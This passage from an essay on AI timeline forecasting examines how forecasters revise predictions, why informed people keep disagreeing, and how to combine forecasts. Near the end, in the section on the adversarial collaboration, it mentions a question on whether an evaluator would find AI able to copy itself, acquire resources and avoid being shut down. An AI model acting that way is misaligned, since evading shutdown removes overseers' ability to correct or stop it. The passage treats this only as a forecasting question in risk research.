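Too much movement means that a forecaster keeps changing their mind without getting closer to an answer, as people do when they overreact to news or forget what they already knew. Too little movement suggests that they underreact to news or cling to their first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. On a large sports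 betting exchange, the movement in prices almost exactly matched the fall in uncertainty, once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

It takes a long record to show that one forecaster is revising irrationally on one question. Suppose someone starts at 50% and then swings between 30% and 70%. Augenblick and Rabin prove a cutoff that would let us reject the hypothesis that this person is rational, at the usual 5% standard, only after seventeen full swings. Their simulations suggest that eight would be enough. A forecaster who revised once a year would therefore take at least eight years to fail the test.

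The test also needs probabilities, but most AI forecasters publish dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of expected values, however much they swing, can prove a forecaster irrational. A forecaster's average date could jump by decades every year because of tiny changes in the chance of a delay lasting many thousands of years. Medians are less sensitive, but they can jump too, as in the running example between years 40 and 50. To judge a forecaster's revisions, we need the probability they gave each time that human-level AI would arrive by the same date.

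A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make it more certain about the date of fully automated coding. The group replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up". But if progress looked slow, the group might become less certain, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Often, and in small steps

The best evidence on how good forecasters revise their predictions comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of its forecasters on 481 geopolitical questions, half of which lasted less than about three months. The researchers recorded how often each person revised, how large the revisions were, and how often they re-entered the old number. They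 measured these habits on half of each person's questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for wrong forecasts made with complete certainty. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Forecasts per question | Average size of a revision | Predicted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
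| Average on everything | 1.7 | 20 points | 0.36 |
| Revises more often | 2.8 | 20 points | 0.33 |
| Revises less often | 1.1 | 20 points | 0.39 |
| Makes smaller revisions | 1.7 | 10 points | 0.33 |
| Makes larger revisions | 1.7 | 31 points | 0.39 |

Superforecasters, the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

People who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Their small revisions were mostly a sign of that good start, so the data don't support advising everyone to make them. Someone who starts with a bad forecast may need a large revision. People who revised often started no better than anyone else and became more accurate as the questions went on. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated every forecast as if each revision had been up to 30% larger or smaller. Revisions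 20–30% larger would have improved final scores by only 0.3%.

This is compatible with the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same tournament. A forecaster who swings back and forth adds to the movement total each time, even if the last forecast is roughly right.

The habits are partly teachable. The project gave about half its forecasters, chosen at random, an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. According to the researchers' article in Scientific American, the trained group revised their forecasts more often, in smaller steps, and more accurately.

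Forecasters of human-level AI, by contrast, may wait decades for any score, and most of the news they see in the meantime is weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters share this habit, they will revise too much after a quiet few months or a disappointing product, and too little after a rare large surprise.

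### Kokotajlo's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo has one of the longest published records of any AI forecaster. The AI Futures Project compiled his median dates for AGI, meaning AI at the level of top human experts.

| Forecast made | Median | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of a "point of no return" |
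| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | Progress mostly as he expected |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | He had just joined OpenAI |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | Colleagues' argument about the gaps left after AI masters benchmarks |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | Conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | |

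His forecast dropped by forty years between 2018 and 2020, but the only probabilities he gave for a fixed date rose from 30% to 40%. Some of the drop came from a change of question, because his November 2020 forecast was about a different event, the point at which it would be too late to change how AI turned out.

After 2022 the date moved much less. In December 2022 Kokotajlo expected AGI in about four and a half years, and in January 2026 he expected it in about five. Over those three years, his date slipped by roughly a year each year, the pattern Muehlhauser had noticed in older predictions. But an unchanged date can also reflect revision. Two years without AGI should have pushed his median later, so if he kept it at 2027 from late 2022 to early 2025 for good reasons, he must have seen enough encouraging progress to offset the wait.

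Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later, and his most likely year moved one year later, from 2027 to 2028. Press reports that compared his old most likely year with his new median implied a delay of about three and a half years. The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

Some reports also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but the website was then using the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, whose median was four years later. Other reports implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had mentioned Kokotajlo's 2028 median when the scenario came out, but the group accepted that it hadn't made its medians prominent enough. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* explaining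 that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI agents had improved faster than the group expected. The evaluator METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured in human working time. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the length he thought was needed for automated coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

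The November 2026 revision was larger. From METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. If a rival model had predicted it with certainty, the result would favour the rival by more than 25 to one. The real ratio must be smaller, because METR's estimate of the total speed-up plausibly ranged from 1.3 to 3. For comparison, fifty years without human-level AI favours the long-delay alternative by nine to one.

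Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast using Bayes' rule, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was having that effect by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But using Bayes' rule this way assumes that the model is sound, and a result to which the model gave such a low probability is a reason to doubt that. The group looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion, so it has moved the date a long way without yet knowing how much less to trust the reasoning behind it.

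### A fast year that made early dates less likely

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt came to think early AGI was less likely, even though AI progress had sped up. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that the length of the tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term. But he had thought progress in 2025 might be much faster than that, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not bring such a jump.

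He therefore lowered the chance he gave to AI that could fully automate AI research in the next few years.

| Date of full automation | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| 2033 or later, if ever | 50% | 55% |

He moved ten percentage points out of the years before 2029, half to the next four years and half to later. He reasoned that to automate research by 2029, AI would probably have to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he now gave that only a 25% chance. AI would then still have to replace research engineers and then researchers, which would probably take well over a year. He also saw a case for raising the chance of automated research by 2033, because another year on a fast trend made the trend more believable, but he thought the disappointment outweighed it.

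One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single product, GPT-5. OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap to run, in which case it would be a poor guide to what the company could build. The objection has some merit, although Greenblatt also used the trend over the whole year.

He had expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated it at four to four and a half months. In the discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a commenter who appears to be Greenblatt first placed his views between theirs, then checked his numbers and found that he was close to Lifland. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Another participant noted that the commenter's timelines now seemed shorter than at the start of 2025, before the disappointment.

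Both forecasters had reversed direction within about a year. This could be excess movement or a sensible response to a slow spell followed by a fast one. One reversal each is far too little data for Augenblick and Rabin's test to distinguish the two.

### From fifty years to five

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. When it opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* in August 2020, the median forecast was reportedly about fifty years away. By February 2025, the median was April 2030, about five years away. It later moved in both directions. The last column of the table estimates the chance of arrival by January 2032, using linear interpolation between the published quartiles.

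| Reading | 25% point | Median | 75% point | Chance by January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 50% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 55% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 42% |
| Between July and October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | 55% |

The movement in the last column adds up to 0.036, many times the fall in uncertainty of about 0.002. But Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main statistical test until total movement reaches at least 3. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,400 to 1,900, so some of the movement may come from newcomers with different opinions.

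The fall from fifty years to five is more interesting because a rational forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has at most a 20% chance of ever raising that forecast to 50%. If the forecast reached 50% more often than that, those cases alone would make the event more than 10% likely.

Two invented forecasts show what this implies for Metaculus. Both are lognormal with a median of fifty years. The wider one gives general AI a 90% chance of arriving within 200 years and about a 7% chance of arriving within ten. The probability that this forecast would later rise to 50% for the same ten-year date is at most 14%. The narrower one gives a 90% chance of arrival within 100 years and only a 0.15% chance within ten, so its probability of rising to 50% is at most 0.3%. If it did, the obvious explanation would be that the forecast had been overconfident from the start. The median alone can't distinguish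 the two, so any judgment of Metaculus's revision depends on how much probability the community gave in 2020 to early dates.

Other forecasters' accounts suggest a mixture of learning and earlier error. Lifland, whose median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, wrote at the time that he and "the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. It was reasonable to revise after a checkable mistake like that. But he then moved to 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, making five revisions in a row toward earlier dates. The direction of a rational forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, so this pattern suggests that he was reacting too slowly, though repeated news of unexpectedly fast progress could also explain it.

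The forecasting group Samotsvety also shortened its timelines. In late 2022 its members gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years, and in January 2023 their average median was 2041, which implies about 50% over nearly the same period. They said they had spent more time with the newest AI systems, thought longer about the question, and relied less on Laplace's rule and similar methods. Only the first of these gave them new evidence about the world. If further thought could change the forecast, the group had not made full use of the available arguments in the earlier one.

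### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

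| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | AI does three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
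| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

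Todd had been more optimistic than most, yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Not every forecast was too slow, since most people correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Todd also thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its 2022 tournament, found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on short-run questions, so a general lack of skill doesn't easily explain the superforecasters' poor result. A better explanation may be that making small adjustments from a sensible starting point works well until a trend steepens, after which the forecasts lag behind.

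Todd's account of his own misses supports this. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to its old rate. He often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

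Most forecasters misjudged one trend, and that error showed up in mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the seven misses in the table are not independent pieces of evidence. Someone who multiplied seven likelihood ratios as if they were independent would revise far too much. The experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their expectations of AI's effects between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

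### Measured progress against quiet years

Each of these forecasters revised mainly because a measurement differed from what they had expected, not because another year had passed without human-level AI. In the running example, thirty years without human-level AI lower trust in the prevailing expectation from 80% to 61%. A result three times as likely under the prevailing expectation as under the long-delay alternative would then raise trust to 82%, more than offsetting the thirty years. A result three times as likely under the long-delay alternative would instead lower it to 34%, close to where fifty years without human-level AI would leave it.

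Forecasters can tell whether a result supports earlier or later dates only if they recorded what they expected. A year of fast progress was evidence against early dates for Greenblatt only because he had allowed for even faster progress. *AI 2027* described its expectations in enough detail for its authors to check them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate as more data came in.

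The single 65% figure can hide large differences between measures of progress. The blog Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue, which is closer to real-world usefulness, had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Both points are fair, and a forecaster who relied on only one of these measures could have justified revising in either direction, depending on the measure chosen.

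Forecasters can also notice progress without connecting it to their date for human-level AI. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues resurveyed AI researchers who had first answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The group's combined median for machines that outperform workers at every task had moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that could be chance. But AI researchers surveyed in 2019 expected several nearer milestones much sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. Their median date for an AI-written bestseller, for example, was 2034 instead of 2059. These views are compatible if the milestones have little to do with the hardest remaining problems. Forecasters who believe this should say so before the milestones arrive.

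## What should a forecaster do about disagreement that lasts?

Most AI forecasts have moved in the same direction in recent years, but informed people still differ by decades. Ord's Forethought essay gives two examples from 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI could amount to a new country full of geniuses by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave a median of 2045 for fully automated remote work.

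Both sides are responding to new evidence. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that "long timelines" used to mean no sign of AGI for thirty years and now often means ten or twenty. Since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier, but they still disagree. People could also still disagree after fifty years without human-level AI, with some convinced that the problem is very hard and others that the original forecast was unlucky.

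### Why disagreement is puzzling

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that such a disagreement is impossible under some conditions. Two people who start with the same prior probabilities may learn different things and revise them. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on indefinitely.

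The theorem works because an opinion carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. One sees laboratory results that favour arrival by then by three to one, and moves to 75%. The other sees figures on chip supply that favour a later date by three to one, and moves to 25%. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The two ratios cancel, and both return to 50%.

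Their updated forecasts won't always fall between their original ones. If each had seen separate evidence favouring arrival by three to one, each would announce 75%. On hearing each other, they should move to 90%, because the combined evidence favours arrival by nine to one. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reprints, describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

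AI forecasters don't meet the conditions of Aumann's agreement theorem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies the assumption of identical priors as a problem, and adds that making honest probabilities common knowledge may be as hard as sharing the data. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem omits. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both revise by Bayes' rule. Forecasters have good reason to doubt that others follow Bayes' rule, since the experts in Tetlock's study revised by much less than their own stated likelihoods required.

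The theorem can still help identify why a disagreement lasts. If two forecasters still disagree after a long and honest exchange, they must have different priors, they must have failed to share some evidence, or at least one of them must be reasoning badly.

### The same revenue, read two ways

The prior in Aumann's theorem includes both a starting probability for human-level AI and how likely each piece of evidence would be if human-level AI were near or far off. In May 2026, participants in an online debate about AI companies' revenue disagreed about those likelihoods.

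One side wanted to rely on plain trends instead of theory, and thought the plainest trend was how much people pay for AI. They argued that people who use a product every day are unlikely to be mistaken about its value, so accusations of hype apply better to share prices than to sales. On this view, timelines can be very long only if sales growth slows dramatically, and anyone who expects that should explain why.

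Critics used the same sales figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in about three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Another three years at that rate would bring it to $9 trillion, and six years would bring it to about 24 times the present output of the world economy. The growth therefore has to slow, and we can't tell from the curve whether that will happen before or after human-level AI. The critics wanted an explanation of what was causing the growth. They also pointed out that professional investors know these figures and mostly don't expect AGI within a decade. A defender replied that nobody needed to extrapolate so far, because revenue of $1–3 trillion a year, still growing strongly, would already be fairly strong evidence.

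They even disagreed about whether 3.5% annual growth was a large forecast. Economists in a recent survey had predicted that rate by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. The first side thought this was so modest that the economists couldn't have considered the matter carefully. Another participant thought growth without AI might be only about 1.75%, in which case the economists expected AI to double it.

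Suppose two people both start with a 30% chance of human-level AI within ten years. One thinks such revenue growth is five times as likely if human-level AI is that close, and should move to 68%. The other thinks narrow but useful products would sell just as well either way, and should stay at 30%. They now disagree more than before, even though both applied Bayes' rule to the same figures. Another year of sales data won't narrow the gap, but evidence about why customers are paying might, such as whether AI is replacing whole jobs or only speeding up parts of them.

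### Moving towards the other view, or holding one's own

Philosophers discuss this problem as disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. As PhilPapers defines the main positions, conciliatory views require someone who discovers such a disagreement to move towards the other person's opinion. The most prominent version, the equal weight view, recommends splitting the difference. Steadfast views allow people, at least sometimes, to keep their original opinion.

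The best argument for conciliation comes from an example about a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each person owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Before comparing answers, both would have agreed that if they differed, each was equally likely to be wrong. Hearing the other answer gives the friend who got $43 no new reason to think the other is worse at arithmetic, so she should be no more confident in $43 than in $45.

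The best argument for the steadfast view starts from the assumption that she did the sum correctly. The figures on the bill then support $43, and giving both answers equal weight ignores those figures. If a sound argument and a flawed one always deserve equal weight when two peers hold them, the quality of the arguments no longer matters.

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* gives other drawbacks of conciliation. A person's beliefs could shift whenever other people's opinions did, and because disagreement is so widespread, hardly any confident belief would survive. Someone who believes in conciliation would also seem obliged to give it up after meeting a peer who firmly holds the steadfast view. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends conciliation but acknowledges that one critic has already written its "obituary".

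Forecasters have a harder problem than the friends, who can check their sum with a calculator. Forecasters must wait years to check a date for human-level AI, and few have records long enough to show that they are peers. But they lose less by moving toward each other's views, because they can spread probability over more dates and still have a usable forecast, while the friends have to suspend judgement about the sum.

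### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his Forethought essay, Ord takes the conciliatory side, at least for most people. His main argument is that a forecaster with a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that some peers see the matter more clearly, although a true peer would see it more clearly half the time. Experts on AI also come from many fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

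Ord thinks part of the disagreement is only apparent. People who worry about AI arriving soon talk about the next few years because the consequences would be so large, even if they think a later date is more likely. More cautious people talk about the most likely decade. Both groups may have nearly the same probability distribution in mind. Ord's own distribution is broad, as his 80% interval showed. He suggests that a reader could reasonably mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster whose dates fell between those of the other two.

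Mixing forecasts means averaging their probabilities, which can give a very different result from averaging their dates. Suppose three experts give human-level AI a 90%, 50% and 15% chance of arriving within ten years, and each would give the same chance for every later decade if AI hadn't arrived by then. Their medians are about 3, 10 and 43 years away, and the average of those dates is 19 years. But a mixture that weights the three forecasts equally has a median of just over nine years and an 80% interval from one year to 75. Under that mixture, human-level AI has a 66% chance of arriving by year 19, whereas a planner who used the average date as the median would put the chance at 50%.

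Equal mixing has a problem too. Anyone who gets onto the list can move the result, however poorly grounded their view. The three experts' average chance of human-level AI in the next ten years is 52%. Adding a fourth person who is certain, for no good reason, that it is impossible lowers the average to 39%.

Experts also copy one another. In the earlier example, two forecasters who had each reached 75% should move to 90% if their evidence was separate, but stay at 75% if one had adopted the other's opinion. Ten forecasts that depend on the same model or chart are worth little more than one. One forecaster who disagreed with Ord's practical advice described a partial remedy, which is to publish probabilities close to the ones they would hold before deferring to anybody, so that others don't defer to an opinion that was mostly borrowed.

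A third objection is that someone with better evidence shouldn't dilute it. An engineer who has spent months with an unreleased model may know things that most other forecasters don't, and an average would give that knowledge little weight. The objection is right in principle, but people on both sides of the debate believe they have the better evidence. The objection is most convincing when the engineer can name the evidence and use it to predict what will happen in the next year or two.

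These objections count more against equal weights than against combining forecasts. Someone with no special evidence has little choice but to combine other people's forecasts, giving less weight to those that copy others or come without reasons. An expert can publish two forecasts, one based on their own evidence and one that also takes account of everyone else's views. Other people need the first for their own combined forecasts, and the expert should use the second for planning.

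### How time reweights a mixture

A forecaster who starts by giving the three experts equal weight should reweight them as the years pass, in proportion to the chance each gave of human-level AI not arriving by then. The experts gave a 10%, 50% and 85% chance of ten years passing without it. Those numbers add up to 145, so after ten years without human-level AI, the new weights are 10/145, 50/145 and 85/145.

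| Chance the expert gave to the first ten years | Starting weight | After ten years without AI | After twenty years without AI | If AI arrives in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 58% |
| 50% | 33% | 34% | 25% | 32% |
| 15% | 33% | 59% | 74% | 10% |

The first expert loses most of their influence in a decade, without anyone having to win an argument. An expert gains weight only by giving the actual outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. The second expert's weight hardly changes at first, because they gave ten years without AI a 50% chance and the mixture gave it 48%.

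The mixture's forecast for the *next* ten years falls from 52% at the start to 32% after ten years and 25% after twenty, even though none of the experts has changed their own estimate of the chance per decade. Someone who kept weighting the three experts equally would still forecast 52%.

If AI arrives in the first decade, the weights move the other way, and the first expert ends with 58%. The third expert keeps 10%, having given that outcome a 15% chance rather than ruling it out. The weights apply to the forecasts, not to the people who made them, so if the first expert publishes a slower forecast in year five with good reasons, it should be judged on its merits and not start at 7%.

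When two experts make the same forecasts for a period, whether AI arrives in that period can't show which of them is more reliable. Suppose both give the same chances for every year of the next decade, adding up to 15%, but one gives human-level AI a 90% chance within thirty years and the other only 30%. Their relative weights stay the same through the first ten years, whether or not AI arrives. If thirty years pass without it, the evidence favours the second expert by seven to one. A forecaster who wants to tell them apart sooner has to find some other event about which they disagree.

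### What happened when the two sides talked

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about the long-run effects of AI. Both projects were more about the dangers of AI than about when it will reach human level, but they are the best evidence on whether discussion brings informed people closer to agreement.

The first was a tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast threats to humanity, discussed them in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, and few participants changed their minds, even among the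 most active.

The participants most and least worried about AI nevertheless agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. As with the two experts who share a forecast for the next decade, few near-term results could show which group was right.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that it would be puzzling for four months of discussion to change forecasts so little if people were careful Bayesians, but less so if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about distant events, where they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. People who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

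Some participants gave more ordinary explanations for the lasting disagreement. One usually waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Another thought written comment threads were too limited for such complicated questions. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The second project dealt with several of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 the researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They found the concerned experts mostly through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the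 median concerned expert for 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion caused little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned experts who lowered their forecasts did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

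Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. They also nearly agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Waiting fifty years to see whether human-level AI arrives would do almost nothing to settle a disagreement like that.

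The participants also looked for questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, about 5%. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned experts would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

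Otherwise, the concerned experts wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy divided them very little. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people rely heavily on those they already trust.

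These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group relies on long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the group's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent track records.

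That reply is somewhat convincing, but the researchers studied only 22 people, whom they chose for their strong disagreement. People also seem hard to persuade in adversarial collaborations generally. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

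### What the first results settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that their accuracy differed more on individual subjects. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

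| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result favours the experts by between two and four to one. Like the misses in Todd's comparison, the four results are not independent, because all of them probably reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Experts on climate technology expected cheaper clean hydrogen and more carbon capture than the superforecasters did, but the real figures were worse than either group had predicted. In both fields the experts were more optimistic about the technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate.

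Participants' accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were no more or less worried than the rest, so the results so far give little help in deciding whom to trust about 2100.

They do give some support to mixing. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. But it didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and a mixture can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

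### Forecasts and bets made in advance

Both sides can learn more from a disagreement if they write down their forecasts, definitions and conditions before the results are in. They can also forecast separately for different futures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. By 2030 readers should know roughly which number applies. Experts who build conditional trees can say in advance which events would change their minds.

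People who bet lose money if they're wrong, and they have to agree on wording first. In the debate about AI revenue, a critic offered to bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would still be under $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Another year of the recent trend would bring it to roughly that figure. The stake was only $20 for charity, so accepting or refusing would show little about anyone's confidence. The other side could also refuse without contradicting themselves, because they hadn't claimed that growth would continue at full speed. Such a bet tests whether the revenue trend will continue, but its result would be much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

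Betting on human-level AI itself is awkward because someone who expects it to transform the world may have no use for winnings afterwards. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the third expert from the mixture pays the first expert $100 today, and the first expert repays a larger sum in ten years if human-level AI hasn't arrived. The first expert puts the chance of having to repay at 10%, and the third puts it at 85%. Ignoring interest, both would expect to profit from any repayment between about $118 and $1,000.

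Such a bet is much less practical over fifty years. Interest would matter more than the disagreement, a bettor might die or go bankrupt, and a court might not enforce the agreement. Bets work better for nearer events that the two sides disagree about.

### Plans that don't need agreement

People often have to act before anyone knows who is right. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient timeline from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may disagree until AI arrives.

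Disagreement among the experts doesn't affect a decision if the same plan is best on every expert's view. Suppose a forecaster can either found a research institute, which takes five years and is worthless if human-level AI arrives first, or choose a smaller project that brings its benefits immediately. The chance of finishing the institute in time is 32% for the first expert in the mixture, 71% for the second and 92% for the third. If the finished institute would be worth four times as much as the smaller project, all three should choose the institute. If it would be worth only twice as much, the first should choose the smaller project and the other two the institute.

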